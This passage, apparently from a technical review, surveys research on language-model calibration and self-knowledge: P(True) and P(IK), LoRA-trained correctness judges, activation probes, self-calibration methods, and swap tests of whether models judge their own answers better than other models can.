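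Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding 20 worked examples improved the calibration but improved the AUROC much less. With examples, answers the largest model scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

The model also judged its answers more accurately when the prompt showed five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. If four of the five agree, the fifth looks doubtful. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and written-out mathematics, perhaps because long answers are harder to compare.

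### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. This probability is called P(IK), for "I know". It comes from a value head, a small extra output added to the model. Training changed the weights of the whole model as well as the head, so this was not a probe on frozen activations.

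For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and graded them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". If p is the predicted probability of "know", the cross-entropy loss for that question is −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's success rate on those 30 answers.

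The table shows results for two versions of the largest model. One was trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks in the table, so the school mathematics problems were new to both. AUROC is in percent. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
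| Trivia | 86.4 | 0.151 | 87.3 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 0.194 | 98.7 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 60.6 | 0.431 | 85.3 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 | 0.164 | 88.1 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 62.4 | 0.200 | 75.2 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On the passages, it gave low scores to nearly everything and did worse than always predicting 0.5. Ranking transferred to new tasks better than the level of confidence did.

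P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can also write its confidence as text, such as "61%". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic. They divided the problems into types, such as adding numbers of a given length, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target confidence for every problem of that type. The method is crude, because an easy problem gets a low target if most problems of its type are hard, but it needs no judgement about individual answers.

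Lin and colleagues compared this with the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own answer without further training, and with a trained P(True), which learned from about 10,000 answers marked right or wrong. Both trained methods learned only from addition and subtraction problems. They were then tested on multiplication and division, and on a set of questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error (an ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin), both in percent. The last row is for a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, chosen on the training problems.

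| Score | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: error | Multiply, divide: Brier | Multiply, divide: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Trained P(True) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with several right answers. On these easier questions, trained P(True) stayed too low and did about as badly as the constant baseline. Stated confidence adjusted better but was still too low. On multiplication and division, trained P(True) did better than stated confidence, which did no better than the constant baseline, and the untrained answer probability had the best Brier score. These results don't show that either form of training is better in general, and both used a very narrow range of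 problems.

### From graded answers to a judge

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained judges on a wider range of questions. They used six models: LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and the chat version of each. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, choosing the most likely word at each point.
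2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Train a judge to predict the grade from the question and the answer.
4. Fit a temperature on 2,000 held-out examples.

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing letters. For open-ended answers, Kapoor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers were equivalent. They checked this method against human grading on five subjects. The two methods' accuracy figures for a LLaMA-2 model differed by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and in mathematics. Searching for the reference answer inside the model's answer was worse, with an average difference of 16.8 points from human grading. Both the judges' training and their open-ended tests therefore relied on imperfect grades.

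Kapoor and colleagues compared three methods for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. Probe is a small neural network that takes the frozen model's last-layer activations after the model has read the question and answer. LoRA uses the same small network but also adapts the language model. LoRA + Prompt drops the small network, adds a text question about whether the answer is correct, and adapts the model to reply "i" for no or "ii" for yes.

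### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA adds a trainable correction to some of a model's weight matrices. If a layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + (α ÷ r) × BAx

Training changes only A and B, and W stays fixed. A low rank r keeps A and B small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. The number α scales the correction. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32, which multiplies BAx by α/r = 4. By convention, B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training.

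Leaving out the second term restores the original model exactly, so a developer can switch the adapter off while the model answers and on while it judges. Training the model to judge then can't make its answers worse, which happened with I-Vanilla. However, the model must process the question and answer a second time with different weights. Kapoor and colleagues regard this switching as a limitation and would prefer one set of weights that does both tasks.

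### The loss and the penalty

With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, and p for the judge's probability that the answer is right, the loss for one example is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p) + κ × JSD

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy. The last is a penalty, with weight κ, that keeps the adapted model close to the original. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word in the answer. It averages the two distributions, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the JSD is about 0.10. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69.

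Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. So the penalty mainly kept the judge from giving extreme probabilities. Overfitting may explain why the judge gave them without the penalty, since training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 16 passes over the dataset.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Kapoor and colleagues tested the judges on MMLU, a multi-subject exam that was not among the 16 training datasets. They used the ordinary multiple-choice version and an open-ended version without the answer options.

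On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gave its chosen letter was already a good predictor of whether the answer was correct, and it was a better predictor in more accurate models. All three judges still tended to outperform the untrained scores, and training on frozen activations was enough to achieve this.

On open-ended questions, the answer's likelihood predicted correctness poorly, even when averaged over the number of words, and it didn't improve with stronger models. The AUROCs of untrained P(True) and stated confidence rose slightly with model strength, but their ECE didn't improve. LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest model with a trained judge, still did much better than the strongest untrained model, in a comparison that included the newer LLaMA-3 models. The training method also mattered more on open-ended questions. Probe did much worse than LoRA + Prompt, so the judge benefited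 from changing the model's activations and from describing the task in words.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers and using the probability of the group that agreed with the original answer. This measure was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained judges did, but it stayed badly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

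### How many graded answers a judge needs

Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers from 200 to about 20,000. Around 1,000 gave most of the benefit of 20,000 and were enough to beat the simpler scores on open-ended questions. More data kept improving both ECE and AUROC, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

A training set of 1,000 graded answers is far smaller than the 24,000 training reviews from which LM-TOAST drew its Amazon examples. Fewer answers can be enough partly because large models make more mistakes on hard exam questions than T5 made on food reviews, so 1,000 answers contain several hundred wrong ones. A large pretrained model also has some ability to recognize wrong answers before any of this training, as the P(True) results showed.

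### New subjects, new formats and code

The LoRA + Prompt judge did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others, even though its training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences. Judges trained on open-ended questions also worked well on multiple-choice ones. Transfer in the other direction was harder but still possible. The probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but a LoRA + Prompt judge trained only on multiple-choice questions judged open-ended answers better than even a probe trained on open-ended questions.

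On a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, the judge gave lower confidence to the unanswerable questions than untrained scores did.

Code was a harder test because the training data contained no code. Three models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy programming problems, and Kapoor and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it passed every test case. The table compares untrained P(True) with the LoRA + Prompt judge, in percent.

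| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, judge | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 70.2 | 21.4 | 66.2 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 47.1 | 70.2 |

The judge ranked solutions much better than untrained P(True) for all three models, but the numbers are small. LLaMA-2 solved only two problems, so its AUROC depends on where those two solutions ranked. The ECE improved for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. With an ECE of 46% and an accuracy of 3%, the LLaMA-2 judge must have given its solutions an average confidence of about 50%. As with P(IK), a new kind of task harmed calibration more than ranking.

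### What the judge learns

A judge could do well by learning which topics the model gets wrong, without checking any answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original grades. The grades still showed whether the model had got each question right, so a judge could learn which questions were hard, but not what a correct answer looks like.

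This judge did about as well as Probe and clearly worse than the judge trained on the real answers. In the pilot experiments for LM-TOAST, T5 relied mostly on the difficulty of the input. The larger models also use difficulty, but they learn something about how well the answer matches the question.

Another comparison suggests that the frozen activations contain little beyond the meaning of the text. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. These classifiers did about as well as Probe on LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, even though the embedding models had no access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answers.

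### One model judging another

Kapoor and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B to judge the answers of LLaMA-2 7B. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC on those answers than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. They conclude that a model can judge answers well without information about the answering model's internals, and that one strong open model could judge the answers of models available only through an online service.

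The comparison doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because Mistral is also the better model. It may recognize LLaMA's mistakes because it can answer more of the questions correctly, and this could outweigh any advantage LLaMA has in judging its own answers.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict which trivia questions A could answer, and then which ones B could answer. Both models predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 86.3%. B predicted its own results better than A did, with an AUROC of 87.2% compared with 84.6%.

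The two studies also addressed different questions. P(IK) is estimated without an answer to check, so the estimate must reflect what a particular model can do. Once an answer exists, its correctness no longer depends on who wrote it. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. A judge that reads the answer can succeed through knowledge of the subject alone, so predictions made before answering are more likely to provide evidence of self-knowledge. Later experiments have tested this with more closely matched models.

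### Whether people use the scores

Kapoor and colleagues ran a small study of how people respond to confidence scores. Each of the 181 participants answered 60 MMLU questions, and most participants could see an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct with a confidence score next to it. Those who saw a trained judge's scores agreed with the model more often when the score was high. Those who saw random scores mostly ignored them.

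The trained scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the model without using the scores. The scores might matter more in ordinary use, where people rarely get feedback this quickly.

### Training on agreement instead of grades

Grading requires reference answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, trained P(True) without them. Their method samples several answers to each question and uses the agreement between them as the target. Each sample counts in proportion to the P(True) that the model gave it before training:

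target for an answer = total P(True) of the samples that give it ÷ total P(True) of all samples

Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem four times. It answers "12" three times, with P(True) values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "15" once, with a value of 0.6. The target for each answer is its share of the total P(True), so the target for "12" is 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8 and the target for "15" is 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2. The model then learns to give these targets in a single step. It also trains on the full text of the answers with high targets, to protect or improve its reasoning.

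Huang and colleagues tested three models on six datasets. The ECE fell in all 18 combinations, but the AUROC also fell in 5 of them. The table shows some of the results, in percent. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems from the P(IK) tests, and the training data here included its training questions.

| Model | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
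| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 13.7 | 3.8 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 12.6 | 8.6 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 87.4 | 16.9 | 68.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 62.4 | 18.9 | 72.5 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | 46.7 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | MathQA | 13.2 | 4.3 | 78.9 | 66.1 |

Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the reply format. Qwen got 89% of the GSM8K problems right before training, so an ECE of 87% means that it gave "Yes" a probability near zero almost every time. Huang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" without dividing by the total for "Yes" and "No", so a model that tends to begin its reply with another word would get a very low confidence score even for answers it would confirm. Training teaches the model to reply "Yes" or "No", which lowers the ECE whether or not the model gets better at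 finding mistakes.

Agreement is also a flawed substitute for correctness. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the wrong answer gets a target of 1. Training on such targets can teach the model to report how consistent its answers are, but not to detect errors it makes consistently.

Huang and colleagues use the scores mainly to decide how many answers to sample. One method keeps sampling until an answer passes a confidence threshold. Another weights each answer's vote in proportion to its confidence. With an average of 16 samples per question, Llama reached 83.6% accuracy on MathQA with either method, compared with 81.0% with an ordinary majority vote. But scores from the model before confidence training gave 83.4% on the same answers. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the trained scores improved the first method by at most 0.6 points. In the ninth, the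 gain was 6 points.

### Adjusting confidence while the model is in use

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a method that trains the model while it is already answering questions. SECL also needs no graded answers. It uses P(True) to correct the confidence that the model states in words.

SECL tracks how spread out the model's word probabilities are. A lasting change suggests a new kind of question, and SECL then trains the model on the next 50 questions. For each question, the original model computes P(True) for its own answer and for several alternatives. Models tend to rate whatever answer they are given as true, so SECL compares these P(True) values using a softmax to get a target confidence. A LoRA update then moves the stated confidence towards that target, with each step limited to 0.075.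 If the stated confidence is 0.90 and the target is 0.30, the update trains the model towards 0.825.

Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from four datasets. SECL reduced the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE fell from 17.0% to 5.0%, which is lower than the P(True) target's ECE of 6.5%. SECL trained the models on only 6% to 26% of the questions.

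The formula for the target limits what this shows about finding mistakes. Each P(True) lies between 0 and 1, and Hedna and colleagues divide it by a temperature τ before the softmax. The target for an answer with four alternatives is

e^(P/τ) ÷ (e^(P/τ) + the same quantity for each of the four alternatives)

For Llama 3.2-3B, τ is 0.7, and the highest possible target is 4.17 ÷ (4.17 + 4), or 0.51, when the answer has a P(True) of 1 and all the alternatives have 0. For Llama 3.1-8B, τ is 3.0, and every possible target lies between 0.15 and 0.26. So SECL pulls confidence down towards a narrow range of values. This will lower the ECE of an overconfident model that is often wrong, but a model that is right 90% of the time would need much higher targets.

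### Probes against prompts in newer models

Kapoor and colleagues found that a prompt with LoRA beat a probe on frozen activations. In more recent studies that compare probes with prompts involving little or no training, the probes often perform better.

Yang and colleagues compared a probe, P(True) and stated confidence at predicting a model's success rate from the question alone, the same task as P(IK). They measured the success rate over 100 sampled answers. Their linear probe uses the activations at the last word of the question, averaged over the model's layers. For P(True), they asked the model whether it could answer the question, and for stated confidence, they asked it for a probability. They then adjusted these last two scores with isotonic regression, fitted on graded training questions. The table gives the average squared difference between confidence and success rate, so lower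 is better. AIME is a competition for strong school students, and MATH contains easier competition problems.

| Model | Score | TriviaQA | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Stated confidence | 0.184 | 0.050 | 0.154 |
| Olmo-3-7B | P(True) | 0.167 | 0.052 | 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.110 | 0.037 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
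| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated confidence | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| gpt-oss-20b | P(True) | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.097 |

The probe was best on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was best on all seven, counting the scores with and without isotonic regression. This model writes out its reasoning before stating its confidence, so it can make some progress on the problem first. Writing out the reasoning takes many words, while running the probe takes less computation than producing a single word.

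*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared linear probes with stated confidence on five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 10 percentage points on factual questions, 7 on mathematics and 15 on logic. The probes were trained on about 1,000 graded answers per subject area, while stated confidence had no training, so some of this advantage comes from the labels rather than from using a probe instead of a prompt.

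Probes were better calibrated when they used activations from after the answer rather than before it. Kale trained a second predictor on the activations from before the answer, using the post-answer probe's scores as targets. This predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration without waiting for the model to finish answering.

None of these comparisons includes a LoRA-trained prompt, so they don't overturn Kapoor and colleagues' ranking. But they do make a probe a sensible first attempt for anyone who can access a model's activations, since a probe takes little compute to train and almost none to run.

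### Why the T5 probe failed

Chen and colleagues attributed the failure of E-MLP, their 2022 T5 probe, mainly to the probe's small size. Newer results make this explanation unlikely. Yang and colleagues and Kale both succeeded with linear probes, which are simpler than E-MLP's network, and Kale found that more complex probes did no better.

A difference in training is a more likely cause. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the added head, whereas E-MLP, which followed their design, kept the classifier frozen. Kapoor and colleagues found that freezing the model hurts performance, at least on open-ended questions.

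The choice of layer may also matter. In Kale's tests, probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse towards the end of the network. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next word, and information about whether the answer is right may become harder to extract there. This could partly explain the weakness of Kapoor and colleagues' probe, which used only the last layer.

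Neither difference explains a gap of exactly zero between right and wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues' probe was also frozen, and it still beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice questions. The T5 models were much smaller, so their activations may have held less information, but that wouldn't explain why E-MLP's confidence settled near 91% after training on balanced data. A fault in how E-MLP was trained or scored is at least as likely as a lack of information in T5's activations.

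## Tests of whether a model judges itself better than another model can

A model has a special advantage in judging itself only if it has information about its own errors that another model reading the same text lacks. Researchers call this privileged access. For example, a town's name may have appeared thousands of times in a model's pretraining data or only once, and another model can't tell which from a question about the town. The comparisons of T5 judges, and of Mistral with LLaMA, did not settle whether models have such access.

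### The swap test

A swap test takes two models, A and B, and trains each of them to predict the correctness of both. Suppose a judge's AUROC is the sum of three parts: the judge's general skill, how predictable the other model's mistakes are, and a bonus s that appears only when a model judges itself. If A→B means that A judges B's answers, then

[AUROC(A→A) − AUROC(B→A)] + [AUROC(B→B) − AUROC(A→B)] = 2s

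Each bracket compares two judges on the same answers, so the predictability of the mistakes cancels out. Adding the brackets cancels the difference in skill, because A's extra skill raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount. In Kadavath and colleagues' early experiment with two models of equal size, the brackets were 0 and 2.6 points, so s was 1.3 points.

### Qwen and Llama on exam questions

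*Generalized Correctness Models* applies the test to Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on the multi-subject exam MMLU. The models answered in their own words, and a grading model with access to the right answers marked them. The researchers used LoRA to train each judge on about 10,000 marked answers and tested it on about 3,500 others. Some judges were given the question and the answer, while others were given only the question and the model's name and predicted whether that model would answer correctly. The table gives AUROC in percent.

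| Judge | Model being judged | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama | Qwen | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen | Llama | 75.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama | Llama | 74.7 | 78.8 |

When the judges could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, and it beat Llama on Llama's own answers by almost 9 points. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of MMLU questions right, compared with Llama's 78.3%. The bonus s is slightly negative, at about −1.7 points. All eight judges were well calibrated, with an ECE between 2.5% and 2.9%.

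Hiding the answer removes most of the benefit of knowing more, and the two judges' scores were much closer when it was hidden. The paper mainly compares them by accuracy. Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. But a judge that always predicted "right" would also have scored about 78%, so accuracy can hardly show an advantage for either judge. AUROC is more informative, and it gives an s of 1.25 points. The same calculation gives 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B, and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B. With this many test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly one point. The results therefore rule out a large advantage for self-prediction, though there could still be a small one.

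The judge's strength mattered far more than whether it was judging its own answers. Gemma3-4B, trained to judge its own answers, judged 69% of them correctly, while Gemma3-27B judged 83% of the same answers correctly. The ranking was similar without training. Among five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. Its AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers was 84%, compared with 63% for Mistral-7B itself.

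### One judge for many models

If a judge doesn't have to be the model it judges, it can learn from several models' answers. The researchers trained one Qwen3-8B judge on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and named the answering model in each prompt. They also trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge for each model. The table gives AUROC and ECE in percent.

| Model being judged | AUROC, one-model judge | AUROC, eight-model judge | ECE, one-model judge | ECE, eight-model judge |
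|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 85.7 | 89.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 81.1 | 86.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5 | 86.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.3 | 87.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

In the third row, the one-model judge is a same-model judge. It trained only on Phi-3-mini's answers, yet it did worse than the same network trained on eight other models' answers. The eight-model judge had eight times as many training examples as each one-model judge, including several models' answers to the same question, so the amount of data may explain part of its lead.

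Including the name of the model that wrote the answer improved the judge's predictions only slightly. When the judge was given only the question and the chosen option, leaving the model's name out of training lowered the AUROC from 85.2% to 84.7%. Most of what the judge had learned therefore applied to any model's answers.

The judge's ranking transferred to a new dataset better than its calibration did, as with P(IK). On TriviaQA, its AUROC of 89.6% matched that of a judge trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for that judge. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA answers lowered the ECE to 3.1%.

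### How agreement can hide self-knowledge

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary test set can hide privileged access because models tend to get the same questions right. In its experiments, pairs of models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 factual questions. Suppose also that B's activations show perfectly whether B will answer correctly, but contain no information about A. A probe that reads B's activations could still predict A's result on those 80 questions by assuming that A will do whatever B does. It would be wrong on the other 20. Its average accuracy over all 100 questions would wrongly suggest that B's activations contain information about A.

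Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared probes on the questions that only one of two models, A and B, answered correctly. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and took the activations at the end of the question, before any answer. To predict each model's correctness, they trained one probe on that model's own activations and others on the activations of the other models. They trained on every question and applied the restriction only at test time. A probe trained only on disagreements could learn that A fails whenever B succeeds, and then predict A's correctness by reversing its prediction for B.

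On the full test sets, only Gemma's own probe reliably outperformed probes using other models' activations, by about 2 points of AUROC on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models were correct, so this lead may reflect better representations in general.

On the disagreements, each model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small. When the analysis also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage for the original three models ranged from 1.5 to 3.4 points, averaged over layers. The paper's summary figure of about 5% matches a different measure, the model's own probe's gain in AUROC over the best outside probe as a share of the largest gain possible.

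On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe led the outside probe by 3.4 points, which was 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect score. That distance was therefore about 50 points, so the outside probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe scored about 53%. Across the nine combinations, the models' own probes had AUROCs of roughly 50% to 57%. The models did have information that only they held, but it predicted very little on these questions.

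The restriction also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. That probe has learned to treat signs of B's success as signs of A's success, which helps on most questions but misleads it whenever A and B disagree. The gap therefore overstates what a developer would gain on ordinary data. Still, the gap appears in every factual comparison, whichever model is the target, and that is hard to explain unless the activations contain some information specific to each model.

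There was no such gap in mathematics. On competition problems, the models' own probes and the outside probes did about equally well. On simpler word problems, the outside probes usually did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of the word problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect, whereas a model's ability to recall a fact depends on what it learned in training.

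Two further results fit this explanation. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew, as might happen if the model were gradually retrieving a memory. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance, so much of the signal seems to come from the model's familiarity with the things named in the question.

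*Generalized Correctness Models* and Ashuach and colleagues both find that, on an ordinary mix of questions, another model can judge a model's correctness about as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* concludes that models have little or no privileged information about their correctness, while Ashuach and colleagues conclude that they have some for facts. The slightly positive values of s in the question-only swaps are compatible with the second view, though MMLU mixes recall with reasoning and nobody has repeated those swaps on only the questions where the models disagree. A developer choosing a judge will use it on the ordinary mix, where a capable outside model does almost as well as the model itself.

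### Signals before and after the answer

Other work has looked for the information inside the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained very simple probes on the last word of a question, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then drew a line from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. A new question's score is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint. If activations had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The midpoint would be (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) would score +0.5, because only the first number differs between the averages.

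The outside predictors were classifiers trained on a separate OpenAI model's text embeddings of the questions. On trivia questions like those in training, the better of these classifiers slightly outperformed the probe. On new factual subjects (cities, birth years and Olympic medals), the probe's AUROC was 4 to 22 points higher than that of the best alternative. All the methods did poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training the probe on 160 graded questions gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

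The transfer to new subjects suggests that the activations contain information more general than which topics a model is bad at. But an embedding model is a weak comparison, because it is trained to represent what a text means rather than to answer questions. Comparing against another language model of similar size, as Ashuach and colleagues do, is a harder test of privileged access.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studies the signal that appears after a model has answered. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, then was shown each answer again and judged whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe to predict these verdicts from the activations at the line break just after the answer. The probe's AUROC was 98.6%, compared with 90.8% for the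 best combination of the answer's probability, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so the verdict was largely determined before the model reached the instruction to check the answer.

An intervention showed that Gemma can use this signal. When the researchers replaced the answer's representation with an average, Gemma could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in a middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the line break's activations while leaving the answer intact had no effect, apparently because the answer's last word carries much the same information.

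Kumaran and colleagues repeated the probe experiments on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, using only the 3,395 "neutral" items because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the others. Gemma's stated confidence predicted its verdicts barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 53%, while the probe reached 87%. Gemma could then revise its answers. For the 663 wrong answers it changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 86%, while Gemma's outputs did no better than chance. On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC for this prediction was only 61%.

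These results show that a classifier's activations can hold information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't include. They don't show privileged access, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare the classifier with another model reading the same question and answer. One of their experiments suggests that the check isn't specific to the model's own work. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own mistakes. Gemma had an advantage on the supplied answers because it could answer most of those questions correctly, but the result is consistent with a general check of whether an answer suits a question.

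### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

The best evidence for privileged access comes from a different task, in which a model predicts its own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. In a swap test on new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The formula for s gives about 15 points, measured in accuracy rather than AUROC.

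More training examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. The fine-tuned model predicted its new behaviour with 35% accuracy and its old behaviour with 22%.

The model may internally compute the response it would give and then read off the requested property. This would explain why the models failed at properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also explain why the advantage may not carry over to correctness. A model can work out its likely answer, but checking that answer requires comparing it with the correct one, which the model would usually have given if it had it available. Binder and colleagues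 note this difference. Even for behaviour, the advantage was not universal. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama (76.5% to 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?"

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller advantage in two-class tasks, such as deciding from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. A model classified one case and explained its decision. A second model then predicted how the first would classify a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

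(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Averaged within each of five model families, the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the errors. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. Explanations of the same answers by models from other families removed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations removed more errors in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but explanations from other families provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

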